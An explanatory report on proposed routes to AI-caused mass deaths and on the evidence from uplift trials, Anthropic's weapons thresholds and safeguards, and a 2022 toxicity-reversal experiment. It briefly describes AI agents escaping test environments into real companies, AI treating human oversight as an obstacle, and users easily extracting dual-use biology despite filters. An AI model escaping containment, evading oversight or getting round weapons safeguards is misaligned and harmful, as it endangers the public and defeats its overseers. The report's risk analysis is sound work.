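# How AI might cause mass deaths: the proposed biological, chemical, nuclear, agricultural and pollution routes, and why their probabilities are hard to estimate

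## What is being claimed, and the terms needed to follow it

Some people who build artificial intelligence think it could one day kill as many people as the worst wars, famines and epidemics have, or kill everyone. They propose several routes, meaning chains of events that lead from something AI can do to mass deaths. These routes involve disease, chemical weapons, nuclear war, failed harvests and pollution. Many other researchers consider such outcomes highly unlikely, and people on both sides doubt that anyone can estimate their probability reliably. Specialists had argued about this for years before the general public learned of the debate in September 2026, after a resignation.

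### The statements of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and explained why on X. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quoted his best-known sentence, that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This sentence describes other people's beliefs and gives no probability. Coxon himself accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and forecast what AI will be able to do. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted him as expecting "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and that acquire real power and resources. He called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure on it but, as The Next Web's *An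 Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out, did not call it fake.

The number came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to pursue. Hubinger replied the same night that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", put his own estimate above 10% within the next decade, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The estimate is his alone and concerns the death of everyone by about 2036, whereas Coxon's sentence runs to about 2030. He also called the risk from existing models "low" and did not explain how later ones would kill people, according to a BBC report reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026).

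The claim changed within days as it was retold. *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, attributed Hubinger's figure to Coxon. Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026) added the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in Hubinger's sentence.

Two other researchers made claims similar to Hubinger's, but not identical. Samuel Marks, who also works on safety at Anthropic and was writing in a personal capacity, said that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", a much broader claim than extinction alone. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quoted Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who was then joining its board. He expects that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, they will permanently lose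 control of it, and if that happens, "most people could die". He did not estimate how likely people are to build superintelligence this way, and his claim falls short of human extinction.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). 凤凰网 reported that he also said in the interview that nobody knows how to make a sound estimate and that an answer of 1% would be silly. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quoted his earlier remark to CNN: "Anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess." These remarks are compatible, because Hinton is confident that the risk is not tiny but does not claim to know that 10% is a better figure than 5% or 20%.

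Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, objected that Hinton's number was not based on science or research. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), Hinton answered in October that he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He added that nobody would get into a car that had a 10% chance of rolling over. Huang is right that the number has no scientific basis, as Hinton had already conceded. A well-informed person's gut feeling is poor evidence of how large a risk is, though it is somewhat better evidence that the risk is hard to rule out.

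### Estimates of different things

Researchers call such a figure a "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom, and these figures are hard to interpret largely because people define "doom" differently. Axios noted that some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. In an interview covered by Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, Hinton gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI systems "will take over", and called that a wild guess too. By the autumn of 2026, news reports were giving the same range as his figure for human extinction. A takeover could leave people alive, so the two probabilities should differ unless Hinton thinks a takeover would always lead to extinction.

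In a 2020 book, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six, and the chance of one caused by unaligned AI at one in ten. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a peer-reviewed survey of the field, reports Ord's caveat that the figures are meant to show the right order of magnitude, and adds that even the order of magnitude could reasonably be seen as partly guesswork.

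| Person | Figure | Outcome | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "doom", not further defined | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Elon Musk | about 20% | "doom", not further defined | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI takes over | Fortune |
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | all humans die within a decade | VandeHei and Allen |
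| Toby Ord | 10% | existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century | ÓhÉigeartaigh |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | none given | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Axios |

An average of that column would mean nothing, because the rows do not share an outcome or a period. (Surveys and forecasting tournaments, which put one wording to many people, avoid part of this problem.)

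Critics complained that the September warnings were marketing, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and that they were vague. The first complaint fits Coxon poorly, because he told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had left two months before any of his equity would have vested. That defence doesn't cover Hubinger and Marks, who still worked for the company. On vagueness, Forlini (2026) wrote in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon's post offered no proof and no specific examples for the public or regulators to act on. VandeHei and Allen urged readers to take the warnings seriously but still called them "impossible to validate or appraise". The vagueness complaint is more damaging, because a reader can't start to check a bare 10% without first breaking it into parts.

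### Would anyone try, could it work, and how bad would it be?

An estimate of the probability that AI kills everyone combines answers to three questions: whether anyone or anything would try, whether the attempt could succeed, and whether success would cause extinction or a lesser catastrophe.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers recalls in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that in January 2025 his main argument for calm was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us all. He now considers his old arguments to be among those that come to mind first and have well-known replies, though he remains unsure how worried to be. One reply is that an AI could be dangerous without wanting anyone dead. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes the possibility of a highly capable system that treats human oversight as an obstacle and alters the environment on a large scale,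 indifferent to whether people survive. Marks cited AI agents from more than one developer that had recently broken out of test environments and into real companies as evidence that current systems already do things nobody requested. Nobody has shown that those agents were trying to hurt anyone.

People can want mass death, though they rarely do. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, hoped to wipe out all of humanity except its own few thousand members. It had the intent but not the ability, and its local attacks came nowhere near that aim. Coxon's forecast of superhuman systems is about ability. It covers what future AI could do and leaves open who would turn it against people. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as cited by Axios, found present systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control.

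A catastrophe is an event that kills very many people but that humanity survives. Writers use very different thresholds for "very many". ÓhÉigeartaigh quotes one of 10 million deaths (or 10 trillion dollars of damage) and another of 10% of the world's population, which today means more than 800 million people, over 80 times as many deaths. Extinction is the death of every human being. "Existential" risk, the term Ord uses, covers extinction and also any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which survivors never recover.

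People can easily underestimate the gap between catastrophe and extinction. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. By one estimate that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas killed 90% of the indigenous population, but the survivors' descendants are alive today. To cause extinction, an event would have to reach virtually everyone in every environment where people live, leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children, and defeat every attempt to understand and respond to it. ÓhÉigeartaigh calls this "a very high bar", even for several threats combined. Evidence that a route could kill millions therefore supports a claim about catastrophe, but most of the case for extinction would still have to be made. RAND, an American research institute, has examined three of the routes against the extinction standard.

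### Three kinds of cause and five routes

News coverage usually describes two ways AI could cause mass deaths. The first is misuse, in which people intend harm and AI helps them do it. The second is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. A third, by-product harm, gets less attention. It is harm that no human or AI aims at but that results from pursuing something else, as when a factory poisons a river while making paint.

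Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, propose a classification that covers all three kinds of cause. They use "omnicide" to mean the killing of all or almost all humans. They first ask whether the event involved an intent to kill. If it did not, the event is unintentional. If it did, they ask who held that intent: a state, another institution, an individual or small group, or an AI. A case that fits several of these five classes goes into the earliest. An intent to kill some people is enough to make an event intentional, so a war that escalated until it killed nearly everyone would be classed under states even if no government had wanted that result. The classes cover every case by construction, so the scheme gives no information about how likely any class is. The classes also do not match the three kinds of cause exactly. For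 example, an AI that has escaped control and ruins the environment while pursuing some other goal involves both loss of control and by-product harm.

A route is how the deaths would happen, as distinct from the cause, which is why they would happen. On the biological route, AI helps someone create or release a disease more dangerous than those found in nature, or a system beyond human control does so itself. The chemical route is similar but involves toxic substances, which do not spread from person to person as an infection does. On the nuclear route, AI that advises leaders or automates military decisions helps turn a crisis into a war. Harvests could fail if smoke from such a war dimmed the sunlight for years, or if crops were deliberately attacked. Pollution is the route that could most easily occur without any intent to harm, as industry expands, perhaps managed by machines, and damages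 the conditions that people need to live. ÓhÉigeartaigh finds it implausible that pollution and similar damage would lead directly to full extinction, but allows that they could leave civilisation much less able to withstand other shocks.

This report keeps to published findings and does not describe how to carry out any of these routes, because working instructions could help the rare person who wants them, and readers can weigh the probabilities without them.

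### Probability, by way of a missed flight

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a traveller's train to the airport is cancelled and, if it is, a 50% chance that no taxi is free. The 50% is a conditional probability. It is higher than the ordinary chance of finding no taxi, which might be 5%, because a cancellation leaves other passengers looking for taxis too.

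A conjunction is a claim that several things all happen. For two events, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). If there is a 10% chance that a train is cancelled, and a 50% chance that no taxi is available when it is, the probability of both is 10% × 50%, or 5%. Using the 5% chance that no taxi is available on an ordinary day, instead of the 50%, would give 0.5%, which is ten times too low. A conjunction is never more probable than any of its parts, so adding a detail to a story can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged.

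A disjunction is a claim that at least one of several things happens. Suppose the traveller could also miss the flight because of a long security queue (3%), oversleeping (2%) or a forgotten passport (1%). The chance that at least one of the four mishaps occurs is at least 5%, the figure for the train, and at most 11%, the sum of all four. If the four are independent, it is about 10.6%. If they tend to happen on the same days, it is lower. A traveller who makes sure to bring the passport has removed at most one percentage point and should still worry about the train. A long list does not by itself make the total high, since a hundred fanciful mishaps at one in a million each would add at most one in ten thousand.

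Claims about AI have both structures. Each route is a conjunction, because someone must try, the attempt must succeed, and that success must result in extinction. (For by-product harm, the first step is that the damaging activity goes ahead and nobody stops it.) The routes together form a disjunction, because any one of them, including those nobody has described, would be enough to cause extinction if every step happened.

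This is also why two people can agree on a single figure while disagreeing about every step behind it. Suppose one person answers the three questions with 50%, 50% and 40%, and another answers with 90%, 12.5% and 90%. Both arrive at about 10%. The first doubts that a successful attack would kill everyone, while the second is nearly sure that it would but doubts that the attack could work. A laboratory trial showing that AI gives attackers little help would support the second person's reasons for hope but barely affect the first's.

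## Biological weapons: what laboratory trials of AI assistance found

The largest trial of this kind took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Active Site, a nonprofit that tests what AI adds to practical biology, paid 153 people with very little laboratory experience to spend eight weeks on laboratory tasks that stood in for building a virus. About half of them could consult AI, and the rest had only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported that almost nobody in either group finished the work, and that the completion rates were about the same.

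The trials measured "uplift", researchers' term for how much better people do a task with AI than with other resources such as the internet. Uplift is relevant to whether an attempt at mass killing could succeed, but not to whether anyone would make the attempt, and it is only slightly relevant to how many people would die.

### Nine completions

No participant had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half of the participants had a background in biological subjects. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in. The AI group got the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Software blocked the internet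 group from using AI tools. Participants received objectives and an equipped laboratory but no instructions, and the people judging their work did not know which group they were in.

Three of the five tasks formed the core. The main measure, which the researchers chose in advance, was the share of people who completed all three. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so.

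Nine completions are too few to support a firm conclusion. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by about three quarters or multiplying them by about two and a half.

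Hong and colleagues had planned for many more completions, assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI (about 14 people) and 40.4% with it (about 31). Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the results also surprised most of the specialists and superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments) they had surveyed. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The null result is therefore strong evidence against the assumed 40% success rate with AI, but weak evidence against a modest benefit.

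The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. They turned to this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had fixed in advance. The estimate is still the most informative single number from the trial. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes cautiously that the trial gave "some confidence there was not a large effect".

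Partial progress favoured AI more clearly. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group had got that far. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who gets far in a task passes many of its steps. On one core task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap in success rates at least that large in AI's favour about 6% of the time.

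The importance of a 1.4-fold uplift depends on the baseline chance of success. Suppose a novice with the internet had a one in 1,000 chance of completing some harmful project. AI would raise that to 1.4 in 1,000, or to 2.6 in 1,000 at the top of the interval. The total risk also depends on how many people try, which the trial could not measure because it paid everyone to take part. AI might well affect that number too. More of the AI group began the tasks, and someone who would have given up at the planning stage may carry on if an AI assistant is available.

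The trial was easier than real life in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, they did the tasks separately instead of as one project, and some tasks were simpler than the real ones. Completing every task would still fall well short of making a weapon. But a determined person could spend longer than eight weeks of half-days and might learn to use AI better than these participants, 40% of whom never showed a model a picture of their work. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the effect of AI in the real world.

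### A fourfold gain on the computer

Novices gained far more from AI on tasks that involved no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of difficult biology questions and computer exercises. ("In silico" means on a computer, and "dual-use" knowledge can be used for good or harm.) Ten had no scientific background and switched between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had scientific training and could program, and each typically did one long task, either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

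That multiple is relative to a low baseline. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study, reports accuracy of about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so assisted novices still got most of the answers wrong. (Dividing 17 by 5 gives 3.4, and the ratio stays below 4 even allowing for rounding, so the published figure is not a simple division of one percentage by the other.) Zhang and colleagues also report that assisted novices beat experts on three of the four question sets for which they had expert scores, but those experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, which makes the comparison less striking.

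The two studies' results differ largely because one measured accuracy on hard questions and the other completion of practical work. A large gain in one can produce a small gain in the other. Better models do not explain the difference, because both studies used the same mid-2025 generation.

Suppose, for illustration, that a task needs a correct plan followed by careful bench work, and that 10% of people with a correct plan carry it out successfully. If AI raises the share of people with a correct plan from 20% to 80%, overall success also quadruples, from 2% to 8%. But if people with eight weeks and a search engine already get the plan right 60% of the time, even perfect advice could only raise overall success from 6% to 10%, or about 1.7 times. At least 90% of people still fail in both cases. Uplift is largest where people would otherwise almost always fail for lack of information, and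 Zhang and colleagues had chosen questions like that.

In both studies, the human users limited how much the AI helped. Zhang and colleagues found that the models alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were either asking poor questions or overruling good answers. In the laboratory trial, participants who used AI more heavily did no better on the only core task that enough people completed for the researchers to check. Novices may also miss wrong answers that an expert might notice, because they have little to check them against.

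### Wrong advice and unpractised hands

Wrong answers mattered a good deal. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on one core task that began with a planning step requiring only a computer, where they expected AI to be most useful.

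In the original analysis, 56 of the 77 people in the AI group passed this planning step, but only 12 went on to complete the task, a success rate of 21% for the practical part. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had not really settled on a correct plan, so lack of manual skill does not fully explain the low rate. When Rodriguez and colleagues looked at each person's last attempt, they found that only 29 people had used a plan that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, almost twice the earlier figure.

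Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper limit, since nobody can know how the other novices would have done at the bench with a correct plan. Those who planned well may also have been more careful, and 17 of the 29 novices with a workable plan still failed. Still, by this recount, much of the failure came from the advice the novices followed rather than from their lab work.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the 2025 models made, and that they cope better with badly worded questions. They expect future trials to find more uplift. They studied the quality of the advice, so another trial would be needed to measure how much it improves novices' performance. The upper bound of 2.6 applies to models from mid-2025 and may be too low for the models people use now.

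### How much of a barrier is tacit knowledge?

The most common reason for doubting that a chatbot could turn a beginner into a weapon maker is that the work requires tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. A chatbot can describe a procedure, but the beginner still has to carry it out, notice when it is going wrong and know what to change. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, is based on the view that an untrained person's main obstacle in biology is often skill rather than knowledge.

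The Active Site trial gives the doubters some support. More than nine in ten participants failed to complete the core tasks, with or without AI. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because video can show movements that text can only describe. The AI group also lost confidence in AI between the second and eighth weeks, while the internet group, who could not use it, became more convinced that it would have helped them.

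Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills that differ enormously in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn to handle basic equipment within days under supervision or weeks alone, but needs weeks to months to run a whole procedure reliably and years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier to novices, but object to treating basic laboratory skill as equally hard to acquire. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students a year, some still at school, enter an international competition in engineering biological systems.

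The disagreement is therefore about whether a dangerous project needs expert judgement or only basic skill. Jia and colleagues think basic skill would be enough for some kinds of misuse. A direct test would require novices to try to make something dangerous, so researchers must use harmless substitutes and argue about how closely these match the dangerous work.

One detail of the trial supports Jia's side. Hong and colleagues had expected one of the core tasks to be difficult because people usually learn the skills it requires from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it with no mentor and no AI. The AI group's most clearly documented trouble was with planning on a computer, roughly the reverse of what one would expect from a simple version of the tacit knowledge argument. But almost no one completed the other two core tasks. The sensible reading is that bad information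 and lack of hands-on practice were both real barriers in 2025, and that better models will reduce the first faster than the second.

Jia and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but the degree figures also imply that a lack of basic skill is not the main barrier. If well over 100,000 people a year graduate in these subjects in one country, and biological attacks remain very rare, then something else must hold most of those people back. Either very few of them want to kill anyone, or the remaining steps are much harder than the basic ones. Both explanations are reassuring about the past, but AI could make the remaining steps easier without changing how many people want to kill.

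### How a developer turns evidence into a decision

AI companies have to decide how to release a model before anyone can run a trial like Active Site's on it. That trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which four new leading models came out. Companies typically release a model days or a few weeks after finishing it. A METR author proposed running large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests, and urged developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.

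Anthropic's policy relies on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company's own rules call for stronger safeguards. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the technical report that accompanied the model's release in September 2026, Anthropic defines two for chemical and biological weapons:

| Threshold | Who receives the help | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|---|
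| CB-1, known weapons | individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | significantly help them to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| CB-2, novel weapons | a well-resourced team | stand in for the scarce, world-leading specialists whom the team would otherwise have to recruit |

Anthropic treats its strongest models as having crossed CB-1, although it says it has difficulty being fully confident whether they have. It adopted this policy in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training build weapons. The policy is compatible with Active Site's null result, because the trial could not exclude a doubling of novices' success, and wrongly declaring a model safe would do far more harm than filtering it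 unnecessarily. The policy is therefore not a finding that novices can now build weapons.

In practice the decision determines who can use which version of a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical work can apply for Mythos. The safeguards include classifiers, separate programs that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. Anthropic believes these measures make the risk of catastrophe low but not negligible.

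Filters also block legitimate science. In August 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests it blocked on Fable 5 by about 85%, while continuing to bar dual-use work, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The company also admitted in its August risk report that for eleven months its classifiers had not covered the platforms through which about 50,000 outside workers gave feedback on its models, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, which used several companies' models from 2025, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards.

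It is harder to judge whether a model has crossed the CB-2 threshold. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, recorded a change to the threshold. As with Mythos 5, the company decided that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold but applied the extra restrictions anyway.

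Much of the evidence came from specialists who worked with the model on imagined attacks and rated how much it had helped, from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4. The experts rated most of the scenarios they had developed with the model as largely feasible, but they had used their own knowledge to guide it. When Anthropic's science fellows tried something similar, reviewers found serious gaps in the resulting plans.

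Anthropic also ran an exercise on a defensive problem, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Five biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using AI, and only two of the teams had expertise in plant disease. Those two scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which entries were theirs, and the best of the other teams beat one of them on every measure. In this exercise, AI made up for much of the missing specialist knowledge. Anthropic decided against CB-2 mainly because the model rarely had original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that took expertise to catch, a weakness that also hurt Active Site's novices.

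The verdict was the same for Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the newest system card, quotes the results of another team exercise. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for work done with the less powerful Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. No entry so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said that they could not have finished in the 16 hours available without the model. These self-reports deserve some suspicion, because the Active Site participants' beliefs about AI's effect differed widely from its measured effect.

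Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 but complains that Anthropic does not explain what score would have put it above. He also doubts that this method would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 decision also accepted the conclusion but criticised its basis. The decision depended on subjective ratings from possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of them on chemical weapons, and Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities. Other developers have commissioned such assessments. SecureBio has carried out several before models were released, most recently for GPT-5.6 Sol.

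The criticism is fair. Two of the three chemists rated a model roughly as good as a specialist and the third called it useless, so a different three could have given a different result. A company judging its own product also has a reason to prefer one answer. Applying the stricter safeguards whatever the assessment finds reduces the harm a mistake could do, but only while the safeguards work and the company keeps choosing to apply them.

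### The cases Anthropic reported in September 2026

Trials show what people can do when asked to try, but there is much less evidence about who tries unasked. Some of it comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published two days after Coxon's resignation. The report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and biological misuse is one of its seven categories. Ground News' *Anthropic Blocks Scientists Tied to States in AI-Assisted Pathogen Research*, a news summary, reports five biological cases.

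The users in these cases were scientists, whereas most trials study novices. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that someone wanted help with a grant application for research intended to make a virus more harmful, and that Anthropic's systems blocked the request. This appears to be the same case that *Anthropic Says It Shut Down Several Efforts to Use Claude* (Barmann, 2026) described as research by a foreign military laboratory. A person planning a secret attack would be unlikely to apply for a grant, but a state programme might fund its work that way, and so might ordinary scientists studying how viruses change.

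Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, explained that the research that leads to vaccines can also help someone engineer a dangerous pathogen. Anthropic could not tell which purpose the scientists had, so it stopped the work without establishing one. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* quoted the company as saying that they had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Some headlines described this as efforts to develop biological weapons, but Anthropic did not claim that the scientists intended to do so.

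The company described its examples as the most notable and novel it had found, not as typical misuse, so they can't be used to calculate how often people attempt misuse. They do show that novice uplift is only part of the question. A trained scientist already has much of the tacit knowledge that Active Site's participants lacked and is better able to notice a model's mistakes. METR's author expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit, success at new research is harder to define, and the work needs closer supervision.

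## Chemical weapons: the 2022 experiment with a drug-discovery model

The most widely cited evidence about AI and chemical weapons also comes from trained scientists, at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, that uses AI to search for medicines. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to speak at a conference in 2021 about how someone could misuse such software. The scientists meant no harm and say they had never thought about misuse before the invitation.

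The occasion was Spiez Convergence, a meeting held every two years. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a place where scientists, companies and officials judge whether new research could affect the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons. Speakers have to consider what harm their own work could do, and many have never done so before.

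### Forty thousand molecules in under six hours

The company's software proposes new molecules and normally gives them lower scores if it predicts they are toxic. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes how the researchers reversed the scoring to reward toxicity as they prepared for the talk. In less than six hours, the software generated 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' cut-off score. These included a nerve agent, several other known chemical weapons, and new molecules predicted to be even more toxic.

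Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins of the company published the result in the journal Nature Machine Intelligence in March 2022 with Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory. They called the result a wake-up call for people who use AI to discover drugs, and recommended more ethical training for science and computing students, controlled access to models, and a hotline for reporting anyone who seemed to be designing poisons.

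Spiez Laboratory reviewed and approved the manuscript before the four authors submitted it. The authors left out details of the method, though the journal's reviewers could see them. The editor and reviewers then removed more, according to Ekins's slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. Publication took five months, and the article then came out by accident before anyone had told the authors. The White House contacted them that month, and the FBI telephoned later in the year.

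Ekins says the paper got more people to discuss the misuse of AI in chemistry, but in his slides he also asks whether the work should have been done at all. He now recommends weighing the benefits and risks of such a project before starting it, and deciding in advance how much to share. This advice is reasonable, since the team took most of its precautions after it had generated the molecules.

### What the number does not measure

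The 40,000 molecules existed only as computer files. Nobody made any of them or tested one on a living thing, and the researchers did not check whether a chemist could make them. The researchers had a prediction of toxicity from a second piece of software. Some retellings state this prediction as fact. King's College London wrote that the molecules "were highly toxic", although the same page says that no physical molecules resulted from the exercise.

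Nobody knows how many of the 40,000 molecules would be as poisonous as predicted, and finding out would mean making them. The known chemical weapons on the list are some evidence in favour of the predictions, because they were not in the software's training data. But the researchers had deliberately steered the search towards molecules resembling one of these weapons, so that weapon's appearance is less surprising than it sounds. Most of the new molecules were also unlike the chemicals from which the software had learned to predict toxicity, and predictions tend to be less reliable for molecules that differ more from the training data.

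The total of 40,000 also depended partly on the researchers' choices. A stricter cut-off would have reduced it, and a longer run would probably have increased it. The experiment showed that software can propose candidates quickly, but it did not produce any weapons.

A weapon requires much more than a design. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, lists past obstacles to illicit production: the need for long practical experience, and difficulty in getting materials, equipment and supplies. The 2022 experiment tested none of these. Suppose a group that already knows of a suitable chemical has a 1% chance of carrying out a deadly attack with it. Giving that group the names of 40,000 more chemicals leaves its chance at about 1%, unless the new chemicals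 also improve its odds at the later steps. The experiment provides no evidence on whether they would.

Brackmann and colleagues similarly note that chemical weapons existed long before AI, and they do not think a newly predicted molecule offers an easier way to get one. Such a molecule would not be a legal loophole either, because the treaty bans any toxic chemical made for use as a weapon, including chemicals nobody has thought of yet. Invernizzi co-wrote both this article, which calls for seeing the result in a wider context, and the original paper that raised the alarm.

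The original paper made one much bolder claim, that a "non-human autonomous creator of a deadly chemical weapon is entirely feasible". The authors based this on their own result and on progress in automated chemistry. Laboratory automation has advanced considerably since 2022, so the claim may prove correct, but the experiment covered only the first step, and people ran it.

Brackmann and colleagues also recall that some specialists feared 3D printing would give people access to equipment for making chemical or biological weapons. By 2022 the technology had not developed as they feared. One false alarm is weak evidence about the next, particularly since AI has improved much faster than 3D printers, but it is a reason to keep checking worrying demonstrations against what happens afterwards.

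### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had far more than a list of molecules. Its members included trained chemists, and it spent years working on chemical and biological weapons. Estimates of its wealth range from a few hundred million dollars to more than a billion. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that a coming war would end the existing world and that his followers would survive.

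On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed 13 people, and a fourteenth died of her injuries in 2020. Thousands more needed medical treatment, and some never fully recovered. An earlier attack in Matsumoto, in June 1994, eventually killed eight.

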